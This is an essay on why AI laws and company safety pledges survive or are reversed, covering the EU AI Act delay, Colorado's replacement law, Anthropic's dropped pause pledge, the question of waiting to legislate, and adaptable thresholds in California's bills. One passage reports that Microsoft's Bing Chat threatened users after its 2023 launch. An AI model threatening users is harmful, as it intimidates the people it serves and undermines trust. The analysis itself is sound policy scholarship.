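Political scientists call the effect of a law on later politics "policy feedback". A law is more likely to survive if people organise, invest or make plans expecting it to continue. Social Security, the US public pension, helped make older people the country's most politically active age group.

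The US Social Security pension might not have lasted on its original timetable. Under the 1935 law, workers would start paying the tax in 1937, but retirement benefits would not start until 1942. The pension was losing popularity to a separate scheme for poor old people, which paid out at once. In 1939 Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous.

Even a law that is popular at the start can be repealed. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and charged richer pensioners up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the full $800. Support collapsed, even among poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

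### Promises that rivals do not make

A company's promise about its own conduct is also hard to keep when competitors break theirs. Suppose two AI companies each promise to stop training if they cannot make their next model safe. If both stop, neither loses customers to the other. If only one stops, it loses customers and perhaps its best researchers, and the public still faces a dangerous model from the other company. A company gives up almost nothing by making such a promise until the danger is close and it has to act.

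A law that binds both companies removes much of this problem, but only within its own territory, and governments also compete with each other. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that many in the technology industry warned Colorado's law would make companies avoid the state.

### Four rules that changed

| Rule | Adopted | Changed | Who changed it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | President Trump | Existing AI policies held back American innovation |
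| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | In force 1 August 2024 | Postponed 27 July 2026 | European Parliament and Council | Technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Signed 17 May 2024 | Replaced 14 May 2026 | Colorado legislature and governor | Consumers need protection that businesses can reasonably provide |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 19 September 2023 | Dropped 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Evidence of danger was unclear, politics were hostile, and one company could not meet the strictest standards alone |

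Changing a rule can be learning, a retreat, or both. It is learning if evidence showed that the rule served its purpose badly and the new version serves it better. It is a retreat if the people in charge gave up part of the purpose or were no longer willing to do what it required.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, along with dozens of others. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. Almost no models had crossed the old order's reporting threshold, so it was hardly out of date. Trump objected to the policy itself, so this was a retreat from the order's purpose, though he would call it a correction. The same threshold reappeared eight months later in California's SB 53, which no president can revoke, although Congress might override it.

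### Late standards in Europe

EU lawmakers only just postponed the high-risk duties in time. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed those duties by sixteen months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, by a year.

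The lawmakers explained the delay in the preamble, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The technical standards, the official guidance and the national authorities that would oversee the duties were not ready. Standards matter because the Act uses general terms. For example, it requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, and a standard would tell a company which tests to run and what result is good enough. Without one, each company has to decide for itself and hope the regulator agrees. The lawmakers concluded that starting on time would have raised costs too much.

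Raposo wanted lighter duties and complains that the delay leaves the burden as it was. People who wanted the duties on time object that the delay takes away protection. A job applicant whom a biased program rejects in early 2027 had no part in the delay, but she loses a protection that the original timetable would have given her. The lawmakers wrote that they were easing compliance without reducing the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with sixteen months in which the duties do not apply. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt until companies significantly change their design, so a later start exempts more products.

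Besides moving dates, the amending law relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The lawmakers also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They cited the spread of "nudification" apps since the original Act, so they were plainly responding to a problem they had learned about since then.

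The delay also came partly from learning, since lawmakers had found that the standards were missing and the EU was not ready. But they had learned nothing new about whether hiring software can discriminate. The new dates do not depend on the standards being finished. If the standards are late again in 2027, anyone who wants another postponement can use the same argument.

### What Colorado gave up

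Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law "with reservations" and asked for changes before it took effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. Its start was still delayed from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

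The replacement, SB 26-189, entered the Senate on 1 May 2026. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it 13 days later, on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The old law would have required reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating. Businesses that used such systems would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The new law drops all of this. From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people when it uses AI that materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job or loan. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain what part the AI played. They can then ask the business to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

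Jones Walker calls Colorado's replacement of its 2024 AI law "retrenchment", while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of attention from the technology to its effects on people. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the replacement, told reporters that the 2024 law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, his co-sponsor James Coleman said the new version was reasonable for businesses to comply with.

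The new law was mostly a step back from the aim of preventing discrimination. A woman who is told why a program turned her down can correct a wrong date in her file, but she usually cannot tell whether the program turns down women more often than men. An annual assessment might have shown that. The old law never took effect, so legislators learned how much opposition it faced and what businesses expected it to cost, but nobody could learn how it worked in practice.

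The new law may still last longer than the old one, because people are more likely to defend a benefit they have used. It gives someone who loses a loan an explanation within a month, whereas much of the work under the old law would have gone into programmes and assessments that the public had little reason to notice.

That depends on the new law taking effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for both this law and a new one on chatbots. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months after the state publishes its detailed rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a promise of lenient enforcement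 would not bind the attorney general later.

Colorado adopted its rules in late November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI, which is challenging the law in federal court, then had 28 days to ask the judge to block it, and could still file in early December. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

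### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into levels and required a higher level for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote in the original text that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version so that the company could lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

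Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests could not show convincingly either that a model was dangerous or that it was safe. The second was "an anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that the requirements at higher levels were "very hard to meet unilaterally". The company cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but wrote that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

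Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, presents it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) mainly as learning from design flaws. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the necessary security by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or something close to one. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much while others carried on. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have been so expensive.

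Others had taken the pledge more literally. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company is now largely replacing firm commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

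Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026, version history), but this freedom is much weaker than a promise to pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave a promise in place that it won't keep. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

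The thresholds had real problems, and Anthropic learned something from them. But it also retreated from its pledge to pause, shortly before keeping that pledge might have become very expensive. We can't tell from the timing alone whether Anthropic never meant to pause or honestly discovered that it couldn't keep its promise, because it would have retreated in either case.

### What held

The EU kept the original timetable for the duties it places on providers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have also survived so far, although New York's law has yet to take effect. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires certain large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) explains. From 2028 they will also need an independent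 audit every year.

These rules apply to fairly few developers, and much of what they require was already common practice. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. A company that already publishes a framework loses little when a law requires it, and may gain if its rivals have to publish one too. The Colorado law and the EU's high-risk duties would have reached far more businesses, including many with no similar practices in place.

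Frontier developers are few, rich and well organised, yet the laws aimed at them have held so far. This does not fit the idea that rules are most vulnerable when their costs fall on a few organised firms. How much a rule forces companies to change may matter more than how many companies it covers. Firms can also organise in large numbers, as the Chamber of Commerce does in representing more than three million businesses.

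A long wait before a law's duties start may also make it easier to undo. Opponents in Colorado and the EU had about two years after each law passed before its duties were due to start, and nobody benefited from those duties in the meantime. Medicare, by contrast, was running within a year of becoming law. Legislators have good reasons to give companies time to prepare, but opponents can use the same time to lobby. An early start doesn't guarantee that a rule will last, since Biden's order was already in effect when Trump revoked it.

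Four reversals and a handful of surviving rules are too few to show which of these features matters most. The surviving rules tend to be narrow and cheap, so it is hard to tell which feature protected them. They are also young, and if AI laws ended as rarely as federal spending programmes do, almost all of them would survive their first year whatever their design. Patashnik and Zelizer report a related criticism of research on policy feedback, that scholars had mostly studied cases where the effect appeared.

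Some of the surviving laws may also have lasted because they require so little. Patashnik and Zelizer note that Congress often passes symbolic laws, which let politicians show support for a popular cause without imposing the burdens of real change. A law that only made companies publish what they already publish could last for decades without making anyone safer. The Illinois audits will be a harder test of whether a law can last, because developers will have to pay for outside scrutiny that many do not have now. The audits will also create work for auditors, who would then have a reason to defend the law.

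## Is it better to wait before making law?

Colorado, whose first AI law never took effect, might have done better to wait. Some legal scholars think legislatures should usually wait, because courts can deal with most harms from AI under existing laws.

### What existing law can handle

In 2023 ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that courts need no new statute for such cases. Defamation law requires that someone publish a false and damaging statement and be at fault for doing so, whether or not a person wrote the words. On this view a developer is liable if a defective design caused the error, or if the developer learned of the error and could have corrected it but kept publishing it.

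The same reasoning applies to other harms. When a self-driving car crashes, the manufacturer is responsible if a bad design caused the crash, and the driver is responsible if they were supposed to be supervising the car and were careless. Consumer law already forbids shopping sites from deceiving customers with fake countdown timers. US fair lending law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022, the federal consumer finance agency issued guidance interpreting this as a ban on using AI models that are too opaque for lenders to give specific reasons.

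Dickinson admits that some cases are harder. A self-driving car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hit another vehicle, and nobody may be able to tell whether the programming or the training data caused the crash. Courts could leave the loss with the victim and her insurer, or make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. They could also presume carelessness when that kind of accident rarely happens without it. In litigation over Toyotas that suddenly accelerated, a federal court let the claims proceed although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug.

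This may work well enough for injuries that one person can take to court, but it is less convincing for the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent. Courts award damages after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it any further once the damages would exceed that amount. If someone used a model to help spread a disease, it might also be impossible to prove which model they had used.

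### Early laws and bad guesses

Dickinson also thinks that statutes written for a new technology age badly. When passenger lifts spread through American cities, states passed detailed laws on ropes, brakes and operators. Many barred anyone under eighteen from operating a lift that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required operators to have a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But lifts did fall when their ropes frayed, and some statutes of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem reasonable.

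Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky", because companies that have organised their business around a rule have a reason to defend it, even if the rule is bad. A bad rule can also spread, as when California's fire standard for furniture in effect became a national one. People only later understood the health harms of the flame-retardant chemicals used to meet it.

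The reversals in Washington, Colorado and the EU suggest that AI rules have not been very hard to undo so far. But those rules were new, and a rule that has been in force for ten years may be much harder to remove.

To explain why legislators get the details wrong, Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals, many of whom could not put it into words. A legislature that wants to regulate driverless cars can learn how their sensors work, but not how much risk each passenger would accept for a more convenient journey. Even scientific questions can remain unsettled. After a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, and they have had far less time to study generative AI. Judges don't have this scattered knowledge either, but they at least see the facts of a real dispute before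 they decide.

His most detailed example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote to stop hackers. Ten years later Congress extended it to practically every computer on the internet. The Act punished people who "exceed authorized access", and once computers were common in offices, that phrase could cover an employee who checked private email at work. Courts disagreed about what it meant for decades. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a police officer had not broken the Act when he searched a licence-plate database for private reasons, because he was entitled to use the database.

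This only partly supports the case for restraint. The Act came to be applied beyond its original purpose, but this happened because its wording was broad, and Dickinson recommends broad wording that courts can adapt. The courts also took until 2021 to settle what the words meant.

### Waiting is also a decision

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser agree that early rules can aim at the wrong danger. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they recall that officials in the early days of steam trains worried about passengers suffocating above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. But they compare waiting for the problems to become clear to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. Doing nothing is also a decision, because companies keep building AI and people come to depend on it.

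They also reject the choice between acting now and waiting, since a legislature can pass a rule now and revise it after learning more. They admit that revision is difficult because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, which is close to what Dickinson and Frazier mean by "sticky." Dickinson and Frazier conclude that legislatures should pass fewer rules, while the other side concludes that legislatures should get better at revising them.

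Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show how delay can do harm. Researchers were already calling for better security in the 1970s, when the network served a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted under the same 1986 Act that Dickinson criticises, but punishing him did not fix the weaknesses his program had exposed, which became much harder to fix as the network grew into a commercial one. However, the case does not show that legislators in the 1970s could have written a good security law, and a bad law might have lasted as long as those weaknesses did.

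This is the Collingridge dilemma again, but some harms can't be corrected at all. Deaths are permanent, and a developer that lets people download its model can't recall the copies. A good safety record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) partly blames those successes for engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

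Economists have modelled when delay is worthwhile. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a new law as an investment. The legislature bears the cost now, hopes for benefits later and cannot recover the cost if the rule proves useless. Fagan and Khan summarise a later version of the model, in which delay makes sense to the extent that the cost is unrecoverable, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule would be worth more later and its immediate benefits are small. AI may not meet the condition about certainty, because by the time a legislature has spent two years studying today's models, companies will be selling different ones.

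The value of waiting also rises with the precision of the rule, according to Obidzinski and Deffains (2006) in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*. This suggests that a legislature could impose a general duty of care early and set exact figures, such as compute thresholds, later. Companies would then have to guess what the duty required, as they would have had to under the EU's high-risk rules if those had applied before the technical standards were ready.

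### How much evidence does a rule need?

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier models, and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. That year seventeen researchers made a more careful demand in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, asking for a high standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily.

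Casper and colleagues answer that this standard can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model insults a group of people, but its subtler associations about them are harder to find.

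Industries have also asked for more proof in order to delay regulation. Bommasani and colleagues recount that a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, but the first federal rule on tobacco, a one-line warning on cigarette packs, came only in 1966. In between, tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while their own research confirmed the danger. A demand for evidence can therefore be dishonest, but people also ask for evidence because they want to get a decision right. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

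The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

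They consider the burden of registering a model practically negligible, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for an outside assessment. Dickinson and Frazier warn that disclosures achieve little if the government has nobody qualified to read them. They point to the environmental impact statements that US law requires, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each. The government's auditors found little information on whether the statements are worth the expense.

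Companies may also fear that what they report will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, as evidence is meant to.

In the California report that followed Newsom's veto, Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms, which is a broader view than the veto might suggest. They argue that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, since physicists can calculate an explosion from well-tested theory and nobody has such a theory for what the next model will do. But the report also recommends rules that generate evidence, so the two camps are closer on process regulation than their papers' titles suggest.

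California did in effect wait, as Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. During that year, the state learned more about the risks from AI companies' own documents. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A month later Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

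### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A legislature estimates that a new kind of AI model has a 0.2 probability of doing severe harm, with a loss of 100, and a 0.8 probability of doing mild harm, with a loss of 5. A rule would cost 15 and prevent 80% of the harm.

If the legislature acts now, it incurs a loss of 15 in either case, and a fifth of the harm still occurs. The remaining harm is 20 in the severe case and 1 in the mild case, so the expected total loss is 15 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 19.8.

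If it waits, it learns which case it is in. In the mild case it makes no rule, because a rule would add a loss of 15 to prevent a loss of 4, so the total loss is 5. In the severe case, a share *s* of the harm happens before the rule takes effect. The rule then adds a loss of 15 and prevents 80% of the remaining harm, for a total loss of 100*s* + 15 + 20(1 − *s*), or 35 + 80*s*. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (35 + 80*s*) + 0.8 × 5 = 11 + 16*s*.

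Waiting is better only if this is less than 19.8, which means *s* must be below 0.55. The legislature could let half of a severe harm happen and still have been right to wait, because four times out of five it would have avoided an unnecessary rule.

Now suppose the legislature can act early and repeal the rule if the harm proves mild. The rule's short life and its repeal together cause a loss of 5 instead of 15, but all the mild harm occurs, so the total loss when the harm is mild is 10. The expected loss from acting now falls to 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 10 = 15, and waiting is better only if *s* is below 0.25. If the legislature would succeed in repealing the rule only half the time, the limit is 0.40.

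The result is also sensitive to the probability of severe harm:

| Probability of severe harm | Waiting is better if the rule is permanent and | Waiting is better if repeal is certain in the mild case and |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *s* has any value | *s* is below 0.56 |
| 0.2 | *s* is below 0.55 | *s* is below 0.25 |
| 0.3 | *s* is below 0.32 | *s* is below 0.15 |

A process rule, such as a reporting duty, can make waiting safer. Suppose that half of a severe harm would normally happen before the law caught up, so waiting has an expected loss of 19. If a reporting duty gave enough warning to cut that share from half to a fifth, the expected loss would fall to 15.2, including 1 for the burden of the duty itself. That is almost as good as acting now with a rule that the legislature is sure to repeal if the harm is mild.

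Whether to wait depends on how soon the harm arrives, how quickly the legislature can pass a law in response, and whether it can in practice repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary.

### What lawmakers know and what they guess

The speed of lawmaking is the most certain of these quantities. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, for example, will start more than six years after the Commission proposed them, unless lawmakers postpone them again.

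The cost of a rule is partly known. A company that already publishes a safety framework can estimate fairly well what it costs to write one. Estimates for broader duties are less reliable because they come largely from businesses that would rather not have those duties.

Governments can undo AI rules, but the imaginary legislature in the example does so because it has learned that the harm is mild. Neither Trump's revocation of Biden's order nor the EU's delay rested on such a finding. If politicians may also repeal a rule when the harm is severe, acting early loses some of its advantage.

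The remaining numbers are guesses. Nobody has measured what share of severe harm a frontier law prevents. Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts expected harms such as AI-enabled biological attacks to be decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, think it meaningless to put a probability on the risk from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. If they are right, the 0.2 in the example has no real-world counterpart. Waiting would still not necessarily be better, because a legislature that waits is also guessing how likely the harm is.

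The example also assumes that the legislature learns which case it is in just by waiting. With AI, it may learn this only if companies report what they find, or once the severe harm has begun.

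## Can a law be written to change with the technology?

When a legislature acts before it knows how serious a danger is, it can limit the damage from a wrong guess by making the law easy to correct. It can word a duty broadly enough to make sense after the technology changes, or write a precise duty and arrange for someone to revise it.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, gave the best-known account of this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, a law is a rule if its makers settle what it requires before people act, and a standard if a court or regulator works that out afterwards. Schauer's 55-mile-an-hour limit is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. (The technical standards that the EU is still waiting for are something else.)

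A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to do the research and settle the details in advance. But a standard costs more to follow and enforce, because everyone it binds has to work out what it requires, or pay a lawyer to, and courts have less guidance in deciding each dispute. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be cheaper when a law applies to many similar cases, and standards when the cases are rare or differ a lot.

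As an invented example, suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and a standard costs $1 million, while each case costs $100,000 to resolve under the rule and $500,000 under the standard. The rule saves $400,000 a case, so it makes up its extra $9 million by the 23rd case. If the technology changes so fast that officials have to rewrite the rule from scratch every year, while the standard stays as it is, the rule needs about 25 cases a year to recover the cost of writing it.

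This favours a standard for frontier models, because California's law covers perhaps five to eight companies, and a rule for hiring software, because thousands of employers use it. But legal fees are a small part of what matters with frontier models, because a developer that misjudges what a vague duty requires could cause harm far greater than a large legal bill.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a standard of this kind. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it could cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm. Those words would still make sense if someone invented a completely different way to build AI. But a developer might not have learned what "unreasonable" meant until the state sued,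 after the model had been released.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, leaves most of the detail to the companies. Each large developer defines its own danger thresholds and must publish any material change to its safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these frameworks. The requirements can therefore become stricter or looser as quickly as the companies revise them. SB 53 would not prevent a company from retreating from a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, as long as it published its justification.

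### Wording that names no technology

Drafters can also define the technology a law covers by what it does rather than how it works. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act listed techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods. The final Act instead covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and SB 53 defines an AI model in nearly the same words. Both definitions would probably still apply if developers replaced today's neural networks with something else.

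Neutral wording may cover too much. In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress banned the distribution of any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Howard Coble, one of the congressmen behind the Act, said the clause targeted "black boxes", physical devices like those people used to unscramble cable television. Those boxes never appeared, because pirates shared free software instead. Courts ruled that distributing the software or posting links to it broke the law, even though earlier cases had treated computer code as expression that the US Constitution protects.

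*The governance misspecification problem* counts this as a failure, since Congress banned more than it meant to and created a conflict with free speech. One could also call it a success, because Congress wanted to stop piracy and the broad wording let courts apply the law to a tool nobody had foreseen. Judges could not do the same with the narrow wording of the Audio Home Recording Act. Broad wording made the copyright law last, but it also hurt people who had done nothing worse than post a link.

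### Letting officials change the details

A legislature can give another body the power to change a law's wording. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, recommends in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) that lawmakers keep principles such as liability and fundamental rights in the statute, and put thresholds and assessment methods where officials can revise them. The AI Act does some of this. Its definition of an AI system is in the main text, which only new legislation can change, but its list of high-risk uses is in an annex that the Commission can amend.

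Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission add uses to this list. Article 7(3) also lets it remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, if removing it does not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Schrepel is therefore mistaken in complaining that the Commission can add uses but not remove them.

He is right that the power makes it easier to add uses than to remove them. To add a use, the Commission must find that it is at least as risky as those already on the list, but to remove one, it must find that no significant risk is left. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas that the Act names, such as employment and law enforcement, though the European Parliament had wanted it to have wider power.

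The Parliament and the Council can each block a change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The power to make changes lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

Officials may also not use a power they have. By September 2026, for example, the Commission had not used its power to change the compute threshold without new legislation. Yet when the EU wanted to postpone the high-risk duties, it took only about eight months to amend the Act itself, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to July 2026. The EU probably completed this slower procedure because the duties were about to start and businesses were pressing for relief, whereas an outdated threshold puts nobody under that kind of pressure.

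### When an agency rereads an old statute

For forty years US agencies could also keep the law up to date by reinterpreting it. Under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision of 1984, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the agency had once read the statute differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now have to decide for themselves which reading is best, though they can learn from the agency's view.

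Suppose Congress passes a law on models that took more than a certain amount of computing "to train". Ten years later, most of a model's ability comes from the computing it uses while answering, and the agency announces that this counts as training too. Under *Chevron*, the agency would have had to show only that its reading was permissible. Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, the agency would have to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one, and it would probably lose because "training" meant something else when Congress chose the word.

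An express delegation is safer. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can authorise an agency to define a term or fill in a law's details. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and gave proper reasons, but doesn't choose the definition. If Congress told the agency to set the measure for identifying frontier models, and to replace it when a better one exists, later officials would have much more freedom to update it than if Congress had left them an ambiguous word to interpret.

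Lawmakers who delegate the power to update a threshold would also have to delegate the power to change what it measures. The supercomputer controls kept using a discredited unit for years because Congress had written it into law. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that lawmakers provide for changing "the metrics altogether", in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes.

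Even an express delegation has limits. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political significance. A judge might decide that limits on frontier AI fall into that category. *Loper Bright* rests on a federal statute about federal agencies, so it does not govern how California's courts treat California's officials.

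### Two Californian designs

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP in training and cost over $100 million to train. The Assembly committee saw that the FLOP threshold could become too high or too low as the technology changed.

The committee was more worried about fine-tuning, which is extra training given to a finished model. The bill made a person who fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, the original developer stayed responsible. But OpenAI had reported that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The original developer would therefore have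 been responsible for changes that almost anyone could make.

The committee therefore gave a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, the power to reset both compute figures by regulation every year from 2027. The division could not change the $100 million test. If a dangerous model came to cost less than that to train, the legislature would have had to amend the law.

According to a digest of the bill in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the job goes to the Government Operations Agency instead. In comments to California's expert group, the Institute for Law & AI complained that the bill's final draft provided for no updates except for inflation (LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025)). That appears to be wrong, since the digest and the committee's 2025 account both describe regulations to update the bill's scope. The institute also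 predicted that such mechanisms would be dropped from future Californian laws unless someone championed them, and this nearly happened.

In his veto message, Newsom called adaptability "critical". Yet SB 53, the law he signed, is less adaptable on this point than the bill he vetoed. Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed this power to meet opponents' objections. Instead, the Department of Technology makes recommendations, and the legislature decides whether to follow them. In the same negotiations, legislators dropped the independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

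| | SB 1047, June 2024 version | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the definitions | Frontier Model Division | Department of Technology |
| What it can do | Change the figures by regulation | Recommend changes to the legislature |
| What it can reconsider | Two compute figures | "Frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" |
| What it cannot reconsider | The $100 million cost test | Every other definition in the law |
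| How often | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the new arrangement as still offering "definitional adaptability". That is generous, because the legislature could always have amended the definitions without a recommendation. But a yearly report puts the subject on the agenda and gives technical support to legislators who want a change. The department may also recommend replacing compute with a test of what models can do, whereas the Frontier Model Division could only have changed the figures.

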